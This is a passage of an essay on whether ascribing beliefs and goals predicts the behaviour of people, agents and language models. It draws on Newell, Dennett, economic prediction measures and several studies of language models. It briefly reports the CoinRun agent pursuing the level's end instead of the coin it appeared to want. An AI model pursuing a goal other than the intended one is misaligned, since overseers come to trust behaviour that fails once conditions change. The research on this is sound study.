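By Newell's definition, however, the machine knows whatever Aunt Bertha knows about the subjects it can discuss, because an observer who credits it with her knowledge and goals will predict its replies. This works for the first hour if the observer only wants predictions. After that, Aunt Bertha would go on talking but the machine would have nothing left to look up, and the earlier conversation would not have warned the observer of this difference.

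Nobody could build Block's machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences then allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied to this objection that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a conceivable counterexample is enough for that. This seems right, but it also means that the example is less relevant to predicting what real machines will do. An observer who has a long and varied conversation with a real machine can be confident that it is not looking up whole conversations, though it may still rely on many smaller tricks.

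Another objection is based on Newell and Simon's remark that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. Perhaps a system is intelligent only if it produces sensible replies without such an explosion. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

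### Watching more and testing more

An observer can try to separate competing accounts by watching the agent in more environments, which can work well if the agent always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's result that observing optimal behaviour across a wide enough class of environments resolves real differences between possible reward functions. More observation cannot rule out the woman's strange pairs, because they fit her behaviour in every environment.

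Observing an agent in more environments can also reveal its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey, presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep doing well across a wide enough range of changes to the mechanisms around them. An observer who knows such an agent's utility function can use its choices to recover an approximate causal model of its surroundings. If the agent always does as well as possible, the observer can exactly recover the part of the model that affects its utility.

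For example, an observer of the medical AI could replace treatment 0 with one of known effectiveness, and vary that effectiveness until the AI switched. If the AI chose treatment 1 until the alternative worked more than 80% of the time, the observer could infer that it expected treatment 1 to work 80% of the time. Doing this for patients with fixed blood pressure would distinguish model A from model B. The observer could use simulated patients, as long as the AI treated them as it would real ones.

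*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for agents that face many goals in one environment. The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot must try a door ten times, and must commit before it starts to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. If the door opens with probability 0.7, the better choice is "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. An observer who sees where the robot switches can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

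Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ the largest share by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For an event with true probability P, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, this is 0.1. Longer goals reduce the error, and more frequent failure increases it. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes need no such model, and an observer may learn nothing about the probabilities from their behaviour.

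Other researchers have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything around them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that an agent only has to do well on average over the test goals.

These theorems give observers a good reason to attribute accurate beliefs to very capable agents. But to apply them, an observer must already know that the agent succeeds across many goals or changes, which is much of what the observer wanted to predict. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that these methods recover the world model by giving the agent different known tasks or environments and comparing its responses, which a friend waiting in a restaurant cannot do.

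The theorems also cover only the knowledge that the tests require. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can achieve every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The agent may need to know this once something interferes with one of them, as the second drug does with blood pressure. Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to does not determine what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Bellot and colleagues similarly conclude, in their work on fairness, that an observer cannot tell from an AI's decisions whether it believes a particular patient would have done better in another group.

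### Looking inside

When two accounts imply the same behaviour in every situation, we can only try to tell them apart by examining the mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob could beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing very confidently. Alice doesn't fold. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards.

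If Alice were a program, her code might show which beliefs and goals she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is *below* a half. But a reader of the code has to assume that a variable named something like "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains and trained neural networks have no such labels, so an observer would first have to find out what their parts represent.

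An observer also has to find out which parts of a system control its behaviour. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", whose estimates of the reward still to come guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. Someone who examined only the critic would have learned before any test that the agent might not be pursuing the coin. But they would also have expected the agent to stop just in front of the end wall, where the critic's estimates were highest, and the agent ran through the wall all 114 times.

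## How should such an approximation be judged?

In its training levels, the CoinRun agent behaved as though it wanted the coin. Even after the later tests, someone can defend that description by calling it an approximation. Newell admitted that this defence looks like a "general purpose dodge", and relied on symbol-level models to show where the knowledge level fails.

Such models make his claim testable only if researchers use them to predict the failures. Suppose that, according to one model, the woman's short-term memory holds about four items. She should then be able to remember a three-digit room number while she walks down a corridor, but forget an unfamiliar ten-digit telephone number. If she forgets the room number or remembers the telephone number, something is wrong with the model. But if researchers only fit the model to her failures afterwards, they are still avoiding a test of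 the claim, though at a lower level.

Such a test also doesn't show whether the knowledge level is worth using. Newell never claimed it was exact, so one wrong prediction can't refute it, and anyone could add to his lists of good and bad predictions. To judge the approximation, we need to know how often it yields a prediction, how accurate those predictions are, how much other behaviour it could have fitted, how much work it takes, and whether it still holds in new situations.

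### Predictions that leave several actions open

Suppose an observer tries to predict how the woman will travel to the restaurant on 100 evenings. On 60 of them, her knowledge and goals leave only one way of travelling, and the observer is right 54 times. On the other 40, given her knowledge and goals, she could take either the bus or the train. The observer's accuracy is 90% only if we leave out those 40 evenings. Tossing a coin on them would add about 20 correct predictions, making 74 out of 100. If she takes the bus three times in four, someone who knows nothing else about her would be right about 75 times by always predicting the bus.

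The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a score in 1991 that takes account of how vague a prediction is. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) gives it as m = r − a, where r is the share of actual observations that a theory allows and a is the share of all possible observations that it allows. Newell's principle selects a set of actions, so the score suits it. If the observer predicts "bus or train" out of four ways of travelling and is right nine times in ten, m is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Predicting only the bus and being right six times in ten gives 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Predicting that she will travel by one of the four is always right but scores 1 − 1 = 0.

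### Short descriptions with errors in them

Dennett considered the cost of a description in *Real Patterns*, an essay of 1991. He printed several pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. All of them started as the same alternating black and white bars, and he then changed some of the dots at random. Anyone who wants to send such a picture exactly can list all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits. They can also send "bars ten dots wide" and a list of exceptions. If a share q of the dots is wrong, information theory gives the least space that the exceptions need on average:

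900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list. The bars are therefore still real when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but not when half are. An observer who can tolerate mistakes may leave out the exceptions and use the bars to predict each dot with 75% accuracy. Dennett thought we make this kind of trade-off when we predict people from their beliefs and desires.

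Two observers can also use different patterns to describe the same data. One may use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while the other uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer. If both could make money by betting on their predictions, Dennett saw no further fact that would make one pattern the true one. This seems right about which patterns exist, but the choice of which one to use can still depend on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, the friend in the restaurant loses little by waiting ten minutes for nothing, but doctors who rely on a medical AI may lose a patient.

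An approximation can make prediction far less work. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is on or off. At each step, a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. Applying this rule to every cell predicts the whole grid perfectly. But one arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can say at once that a glider will be 1,000 squares further along after 4,000 steps, and will be wrong only if it runs into something. Such shapes can be combined to build a computer, which could in principle run a chess program. An observer could then predict parts of the grid by working out good chess moves instead of applying the rule to each cell.

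This last shortcut helps only an observer who can find the moves. Knowing that a grandmaster wants to win lets an observer predict the exact move only if the observer plays about as well as the grandmaster.

### How much of the predictable part a model captures

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the behaviour is. Being right 55% of the time would be excellent for someone predicting whether a share price will rise, and terrible for someone predicting where the Earth will be. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model's error with two others, the error of a simple baseline and the lowest error that anyone could achieve with the same information:

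completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

If these errors are 0.25 for the baseline, 0.15 for the model and 0.05 for the best possible prediction, the model removes 0.10 of the 0.20 that could be removed, so its completeness is 50%.

The researchers use a lookup table to estimate the lowest achievable error. In one application, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest guaranteed sum they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. For each lottery, the table's prediction is the average answer in one part of the data, which the researchers check against the rest. The baseline prediction is the lottery's average payout. Expected utility theory lets the value of money rise more or less steeply, while cumulative prospect theory also lets people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. The errors are averages of the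 squared differences between predictions and answers.

| Prediction | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Nearly all of prospect theory's error, which looks large, comes from students disagreeing about the same lottery. No rule that uses only the prizes and the odds could remove that part of the error.

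The 11% may be unfair to expected utility, because the formula in the paper uses a lottery's expected utility as the predicted sum of money without converting it back into money. Suppose the utility of money is its square root, and a lottery offers a 50% chance of 100 francs. Its expected utility is 5, which is the utility of a sure 25 francs, but the formula predicts 5 francs. Fitting the formula to real answers therefore pushes the utility function towards a straight line, on which utility and money are equal. The fitted curve was almost straight. A model that converts utility back into money might do better.

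A simpler account of rational choice did well in another application, predicting people's first attempts at games. Each player had three possible actions, so random guesses were wrong two times in three. The researchers used a model in which players differ in how far they think ahead, but for these games its best prediction was always the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who picks at random. This is a knowledge-level prediction for someone who wants a high payoff and has no idea what the opponent will do. In games where this action was much better than the others, the rule of predicting it was wrong 28% of the time and the lookup table 27%, so the rule was 97% complete. In games where no action was always worse than another, the rule was wrong 49% of the time and the table 41%, so the rule was 68% complete.

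People asked to imitate a series of coin tosses tend to think tails is more likely after a run of heads. Models of this mistake predict their next "toss" better than chance, but the best of these models was only 24% complete.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, reports several studies in which economic models were nearly complete. Completeness is relative to the information that the observer uses. If the friend in the restaurant makes the best possible use of what he knows about the town and the woman's plans, his predictions are 100% complete, but they will still be wrong whenever she forgets. A model can therefore be complete in this sense and still be radically incomplete in Newell's. When a model's score is high, researchers should look for new information, such as facts about memory. A low score suggests that they have missed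 something in the information they already have.

### How much else the model could have fitted

A model that can fit anything will also fit what people actually do. Shah's utility function, which rewards an agent for whatever it does, would be 100% complete for any behaviour. To detect this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure a model's *restrictiveness*. They invent data at random, subject to a few basic assumptions such as that people prefer more money to less, and fit the model to each invented data set. Then

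restrictiveness = average of (model's error / baseline's error) over the invented data sets.

A score of 0 means the model fits all of the invented data perfectly, and a score of 1 means it never fits better than the baseline. They applied this measure to the 25 Zurich lotteries that involved gains, using 100 sets of invented answers.

| What the model can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
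|---|---|---|
| Value of money (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |
| Value of money and one setting for probabilities | 84% | 0.43 |
| Two settings for probabilities | 91% | 0.49 |
| All three (prospect theory) | 95% | 0.29 |

With all three settings, prospect theory would be about 71% complete for answers invented at random, so its 95% for real answers is less impressive than it looks. Removing the setting for the value of money lowers completeness by only four percentage points and makes the model much more restrictive. Expected utility, in the form tested, was 18% complete for real answers and 19% complete on average for invented ones. It rules out a great deal, but it fits real answers no better than invented ones.

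Restrictiveness depends on which data the researchers count as conceivable. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly changed how they drew the invented answers, prospect theory's restrictiveness score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. It was 0.50 for a set of lotteries with three outcomes instead of two.

Another weakness of the usual measure of completeness is that it scores a theory at the settings that fit best, which an observer can learn only from the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a measure that spreads the theory's prediction over all the settings the theory allows, and gives it a lower score if many of them fit badly. This better reflects the position of someone who has to predict before seeing any behaviour.

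### Purchases that contradict each other

Economists can also test whether choices are rational without assuming any formula for utility. Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that some utility function fits a finite list of purchases unless the purchases contradict one another. Suppose the woman buys fruit on two days and always prefers more fruit to less.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other day's fruit |
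|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £10 | £9 |
| Tuesday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 5 pears | £12 | £8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's fruit and had £1 left to spend on more, so she seems to prefer Monday's. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's fruit and had £4 left, so she seems to prefer Tuesday's. No utility function fits both purchases.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradiction is. An observer assumes that she may waste some of her money, and so counts a purchase as evidence that she prefers it to other fruit only if that fruit would have cost less than a share e of what she paid. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. Dismissing Monday's evidence means allowing for £1 of waste in £10, and dismissing Tuesday's means allowing for £4 in £12. Either removes the contradiction, so the observer chooses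 the smaller allowance, 10%, and the index is 0.9.

A high index can be too easy to achieve. If prices stay the same and she has twice as much money on Tuesday, her purchases on the two days cannot contradict each other as long as she spends all her money, even if she picks fruit at random. Some researchers therefore compare people's scores with those of random purchases from the same budgets, which serves the same purpose as restrictiveness. A low index can also mislead, since she may have stopped liking apples overnight.

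### New people and new lotteries

The CoinRun agent failed because its situation changed, and none of these measures tests for that kind of failure. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted models to the choices of some groups of people and used them to predict the choices of another group. They divided the prediction error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred model predicted the new group's choices as well as the best of the directly fitted models.

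They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible methods from machine learning. Within a single group, the flexible methods usually predicted slightly better. Across groups, prospect theory's ratios mostly lay between 1.02 and 2.62. The ratios for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, mostly lay between 1.02 and 6.42. The random forest could therefore do as well as prospect theory, but its bad predictions were much worse.

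The main reason was that the lotteries differed. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had faced the same lotteries, all the methods carried over about equally well. Prospect theory has an advantage with new lotteries because it specifies how the answer depends on the prizes and the odds, whereas the forest has to learn this from the lotteries in its training data. Predictions from knowledge and goals should have the same advantage, since they specify how an action depends on the situation. But they carry over only if the observer has ascribed the right goal, and a goal can be simple and general, as "it wants the coin" was, and still be wrong.

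### What Centaur adds

A lookup table needs many answers to the same question. Where each situation is different, researchers can use the best flexible predictor available, which gives a lower bound on how much improvement is possible. The most ambitious one for human choice is Centaur, which *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced in 2025. Its developers further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on written records of psychology experiments. The records covered 160 experiments, about 60,000 people and 10 million choices (*Not Even Wrong*, 2025). Centaur predicted people's choices better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, so those models had missed some regularities.

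Centaur's advantage is less clear on unfamiliar tasks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur did about as well as a specialised model on a gambling task from its training. The specialised model predicted people better on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not trained on. In this test, people have to discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. When Centaur took the test itself, it made many more errors than people do, often by sticking to a rule that no longer applied.

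Critics also doubt that Centaur uses the information a person would use. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) raises the possibility that a person's earlier choices contain everything that helps to predict the next one, so Centaur could ignore the instructions, the options and the results. Another suspicion is that Centaur relies on the repetitive format of the records. Two earlier studies examined such shortcuts, but each covered only four experiments and neither could separate the content of the records from their format. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also suggests that hidden regularities in the data may explain part of Centaur's success.

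Other objections would apply even if Centaur predicted perfectly. *Not Even Wrong* criticizes Centaur for modelling behaviour without modelling thought. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur doesn't really perform 160 different tasks, because in every one it completes a story about an experiment.

These are good reasons not to treat Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less if we want to know how much better we could predict behaviour than models of rational choice do. If people often repeat their last choice, a purely rational model misses a predictable part of their behaviour, and a predictor that uses this pattern is a real improvement. But Centaur's accuracy doesn't show where the improvement comes from. Part of it may come from limits on people's memory and attention, which resource-rational models try to capture. Another part may come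 from individual tastes, which an observer could infer from the same earlier choices and describe at the knowledge level.

### Is there an agent to describe?

Measures of human choice take for granted that people have goals. With an unfamiliar system, an observer may first want to know whether it helps to ascribe any. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. One treats the system as a device, with a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. The other treats it as an agent that has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

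P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible rules or goals. The observer can give more weight to shorter descriptions, which reflects Dennett's concern with economy. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat the room if it is too cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". For a network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of all its weights.

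They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device rules, each step depended on the previous step and whatever was in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons.

| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | about 900 to 1 |
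| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 100,000 to 1 |
| Took 100 random steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The odds only compare the two kinds of description with each other, so the better one may still predict poorly. In the last row, assuming that all four directions were equally likely at every step would have predicted the random path better than either kind.

The result also depends on which descriptions the observer thinks of. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description did far worse than the device description, but it did far better once the observer allowed the goal to change. *Discovering Agents* (2022) also notes that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal can hardly be a shorter description than the behaviour itself.

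MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use pure chance as the comparison. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. For a single decision between n actions, the score is

max over β of E[ln P_β(action)] − ln(1/n),

where P_β is the probability that the goal gives to the action the system takes. The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal, and the observer chooses whichever value predicts best. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The score is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

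A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such regular failure is no more accidental than regular success, and they mention that one could make its score negative.

In a test with a larger grid, enlarging the goal area lowered the score for reaching the goal, even though the system still behaved as well as possible. More ways of moving led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the system was trying. Restrictiveness rests on the same idea. The score shares a weakness with utility theory, because any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. The paper avoids this by measuring goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. Even then, a system may get a low score because nobody measured the goal it was pursuing, and its score may change when its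 surroundings do.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse going after a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. They also imagine a mouse that sees another moving away from the cheese and has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To model either mouse, an observer has to model what it thinks about the other, and the calculation soon becomes too large. A score does depend on the goals and the model that the observer chooses, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Once the observer has chosen cheese as the goal, a mouse that ignores cheese will score close to 0, whatever the observer hoped to find.

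All these tests compare predictions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose one that examines the system's internal states instead. The observer assigns each state a belief, expressed as probabilities. The interpretation is consistent if every input moves the system to a state whose belief is the one Bayes' rule requires, and if the system always takes the best action for its current belief and some goal.

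In their example, the internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. The observer reads it as the probability that some hidden condition is "on".

1. The number is 0.5, and the machine takes the action that its rule prescribes for any number of at least 0.1188.
2. According to the model that the observer ascribes to it, the condition will now be on with probability 0.45. A certain signal appears 90% of the time if it is on and 40% of the time if it is off.
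3. The signal arrives. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of (0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.
4. The machine's own formula, which contains no mention of beliefs, moves the number from 0.5 to exactly 0.648.

The machine can pass even if its beliefs are false. When the ascribed model is wrong about the machine's surroundings, the machine reasons consistently but acts badly. The test therefore distinguishes a mistaken belief from a failure to act on a correct one, whereas a wrong prediction could result from either.

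The drawback is that the observer must already know how the system works inside, which the knowledge level was meant to make unnecessary. The test also requires exact updating. A machine that moved from 0.5 to 0.65 would fail under this interpretation, though nobody would notice the difference in an everyday situation such as meeting a friend at a restaurant. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule, which presumably include most people and most trained networks.

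## How well do beliefs and goals predict what language models do?

People who use a large language model usually see only its text, so they cannot apply Biehl and Virgo's test to its internal states. But they can infer what it seems to believe from some of its answers, and check whether that belief predicts its other answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried this on nine models.

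### One belief and sixteen questions

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each, and each involved a true-or-false question. In the first domain, the model read the profile of a patient in an American health survey, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them and vote them out. The question was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment and judged whether the average result was higher in one group than in the other.

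The model answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the unknown was to be true: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 also told the model what to base its decision on, using three kinds of wording at four levels. At the 20% level, the three wordings for kidney disease were in effect:

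- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.

If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4p − (1 − p) is above 0, which means when p is above 20%. The same calculation applies to the costs, so a model that had one consistent belief and pursued the stated goals would answer all three the same way.

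Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For decision j, the chance of a yes is given by

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α_j + β_j ln[z / (1 − z)], with β_j > 0.

Here α_j represents how readily the model answers yes to that question, and β_j how sharply its answer depends on the belief. For example, if α_j is 2.8 and β_j is 2, a belief of 10% gives a 17% chance of yes, a belief of 20% gives about 50%, and a belief of 30% gives 75%. For questions that ask for a probability, the formula makes the answers scatter around z.

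Because β_j must be positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely, so some patterns of answers will not fit. If the formulas were unrestricted, one number could encode any pattern, and the fit would be as empty as the one Shah's utility function gives.

They estimated α and β from part of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly. Chance would give 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. Both figures were much lower for weaker models. Allowing two numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not improve the predictions.

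For the best models, a user could get most of this benefit by asking for the model's probability. That answer alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all its other answers combined.

Some of this success may come from obvious differences between cases. An elderly patient with diabetes is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy young one, so an observer with some medical knowledge could rank many of the answers without considering what the model believes. In the harder transfer tests, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two kinds of wording and predicted decisions under the third, fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, or did both at once. They kept α and β the same and entered the threshold that each question implied. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the answers almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variance.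 An observer who had seen such a model decide which patients to screen could predict whether it would bet on a player being a werewolf, provided they knew some of its other answers about that player.

Weaker models did much worse in the transfer tests, partly because their thresholds changed with the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Their answers still tended to rise and fall together, so a belief was of some use for prediction, but an observer would also have to learn how the model responds to each wording. These wording effects were largely absent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper compares.

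The study covers only single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns. Most of the decision questions included a goal for the model, so the results show that strong models act on stated goals. This behaviour is easier to predict than behaviour driven by unstated goals. A model can also pass the test with false beliefs, as a machine can pass Biehl and Virgo's test.

### Facts that come out in one direction

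Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from a model's answers. Predictions are less reliable if the observer instead starts from what the model has learned and assumes that it also knows the obvious consequences.

Anyone who knows that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer should be able to name a son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who had composed a non-existent piece of music. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could give the name from the description in 97% of tests. When the name came first in training, the model almost never could, and it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

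The models could reverse a fact when the sentence stating it was in the prompt. They had the information and could make the inference, but training on a sentence did not make the reverse available. A printed telephone directory is similarly hard to use in reverse, except that a reader who searches long enough can find the owner of a number.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", so a fair test of reversal needs a true inverse, as "child of" is for "parent of".

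Newer models cover far more facts than older ones but still have trouble recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. The standard for knowing a fact was strict, since the model had to be able to usually answer each of four questions about it, two in each direction, without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first.

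Reverse questions were still harder than direct ones. In multiple-choice tests, however, the models chose the right answer as often for reverse questions as for direct ones, so they had not simply failed to learn the facts. When allowed to reason before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

Oddly, reasoning helps even with questions that have no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning brings out answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. But if the model makes up facts while it reasons, its final answer is more likely to be false. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not do their best reasoning of this kind by default, although further training can improve it. To predict whether a model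 will produce a fact, an observer therefore needs to know three things that do not concern what the model knows or wants: how common the fact is, which way round the question goes, and whether the model will reason first.

Other researchers have changed the training itself, by hiding some of the words in a passage and making the model fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two such methods on invented celebrities. The models answered 86% of the reverse questions correctly with one method and 45% with the other, compared with almost none after ordinary training. Both methods failed completely if the training never hid the name that the reverse question asked for.

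Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The two remained far apart, and a simple classifier detected no distinctive step from one to the other. This suggests that the models stored the two separately, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated link. If they were stored separately, a model that answers correctly in both directions may still miss a third consequence of the same fact.

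### Correct answers that a model does not give

Models may also contain information that hardly affects what they write. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in three fairly small models, using about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a product. They generated 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. Then they trained a classifier to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. They trained it on other questions, so it could not have memorised these answers.

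One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how likely the model Gemma 2 was to write each answer and how the classifier scored it.

| Answer | Correct | Chance of writing it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
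| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. For one question with two correct and four incorrect answers, ranking the answers by the model's chance of writing them puts three of the eight pairs in the right order, while the classifier gets all eight right. Across all the questions, the classifier's measure of knowledge was on average 40% higher than the best measure based on the models' outputs, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

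Whether the model knows these answers depends on how knowledge is defined. By Newell's definition, it does not know an answer that never influences its behaviour, just as Shah's twitching robot did not know what its idle part predicted. But a model's answers to open questions are only part of its behaviour. The same models ranked answers better when asked whether a proposed answer was true, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out some of this hidden knowledge. Failing to get an answer with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model does not know it.

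### Knowing what to do and doing something else

A model can also state the relevant knowledge and then not act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this "knowing-doing gap" in noughts and crosses and in games where a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. They also found that models were greedy, meaning that they settled too early on an option that had done well. Training the models on their own reasoning, with rewards for good results, made them try more options and narrowed the gap.

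A similar gap appears in models' judgements of their own reliability. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, cite evidence that models can have signals of how reliable they are and still not use them when deciding what to do. This is worse for an observer than if the model had no such signals, because a model that correctly says it is unsure may go ahead anyway.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%, so a careful builder measures each block several times and averages the results. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate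 a block's height when that was its whole task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always estimated that well and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

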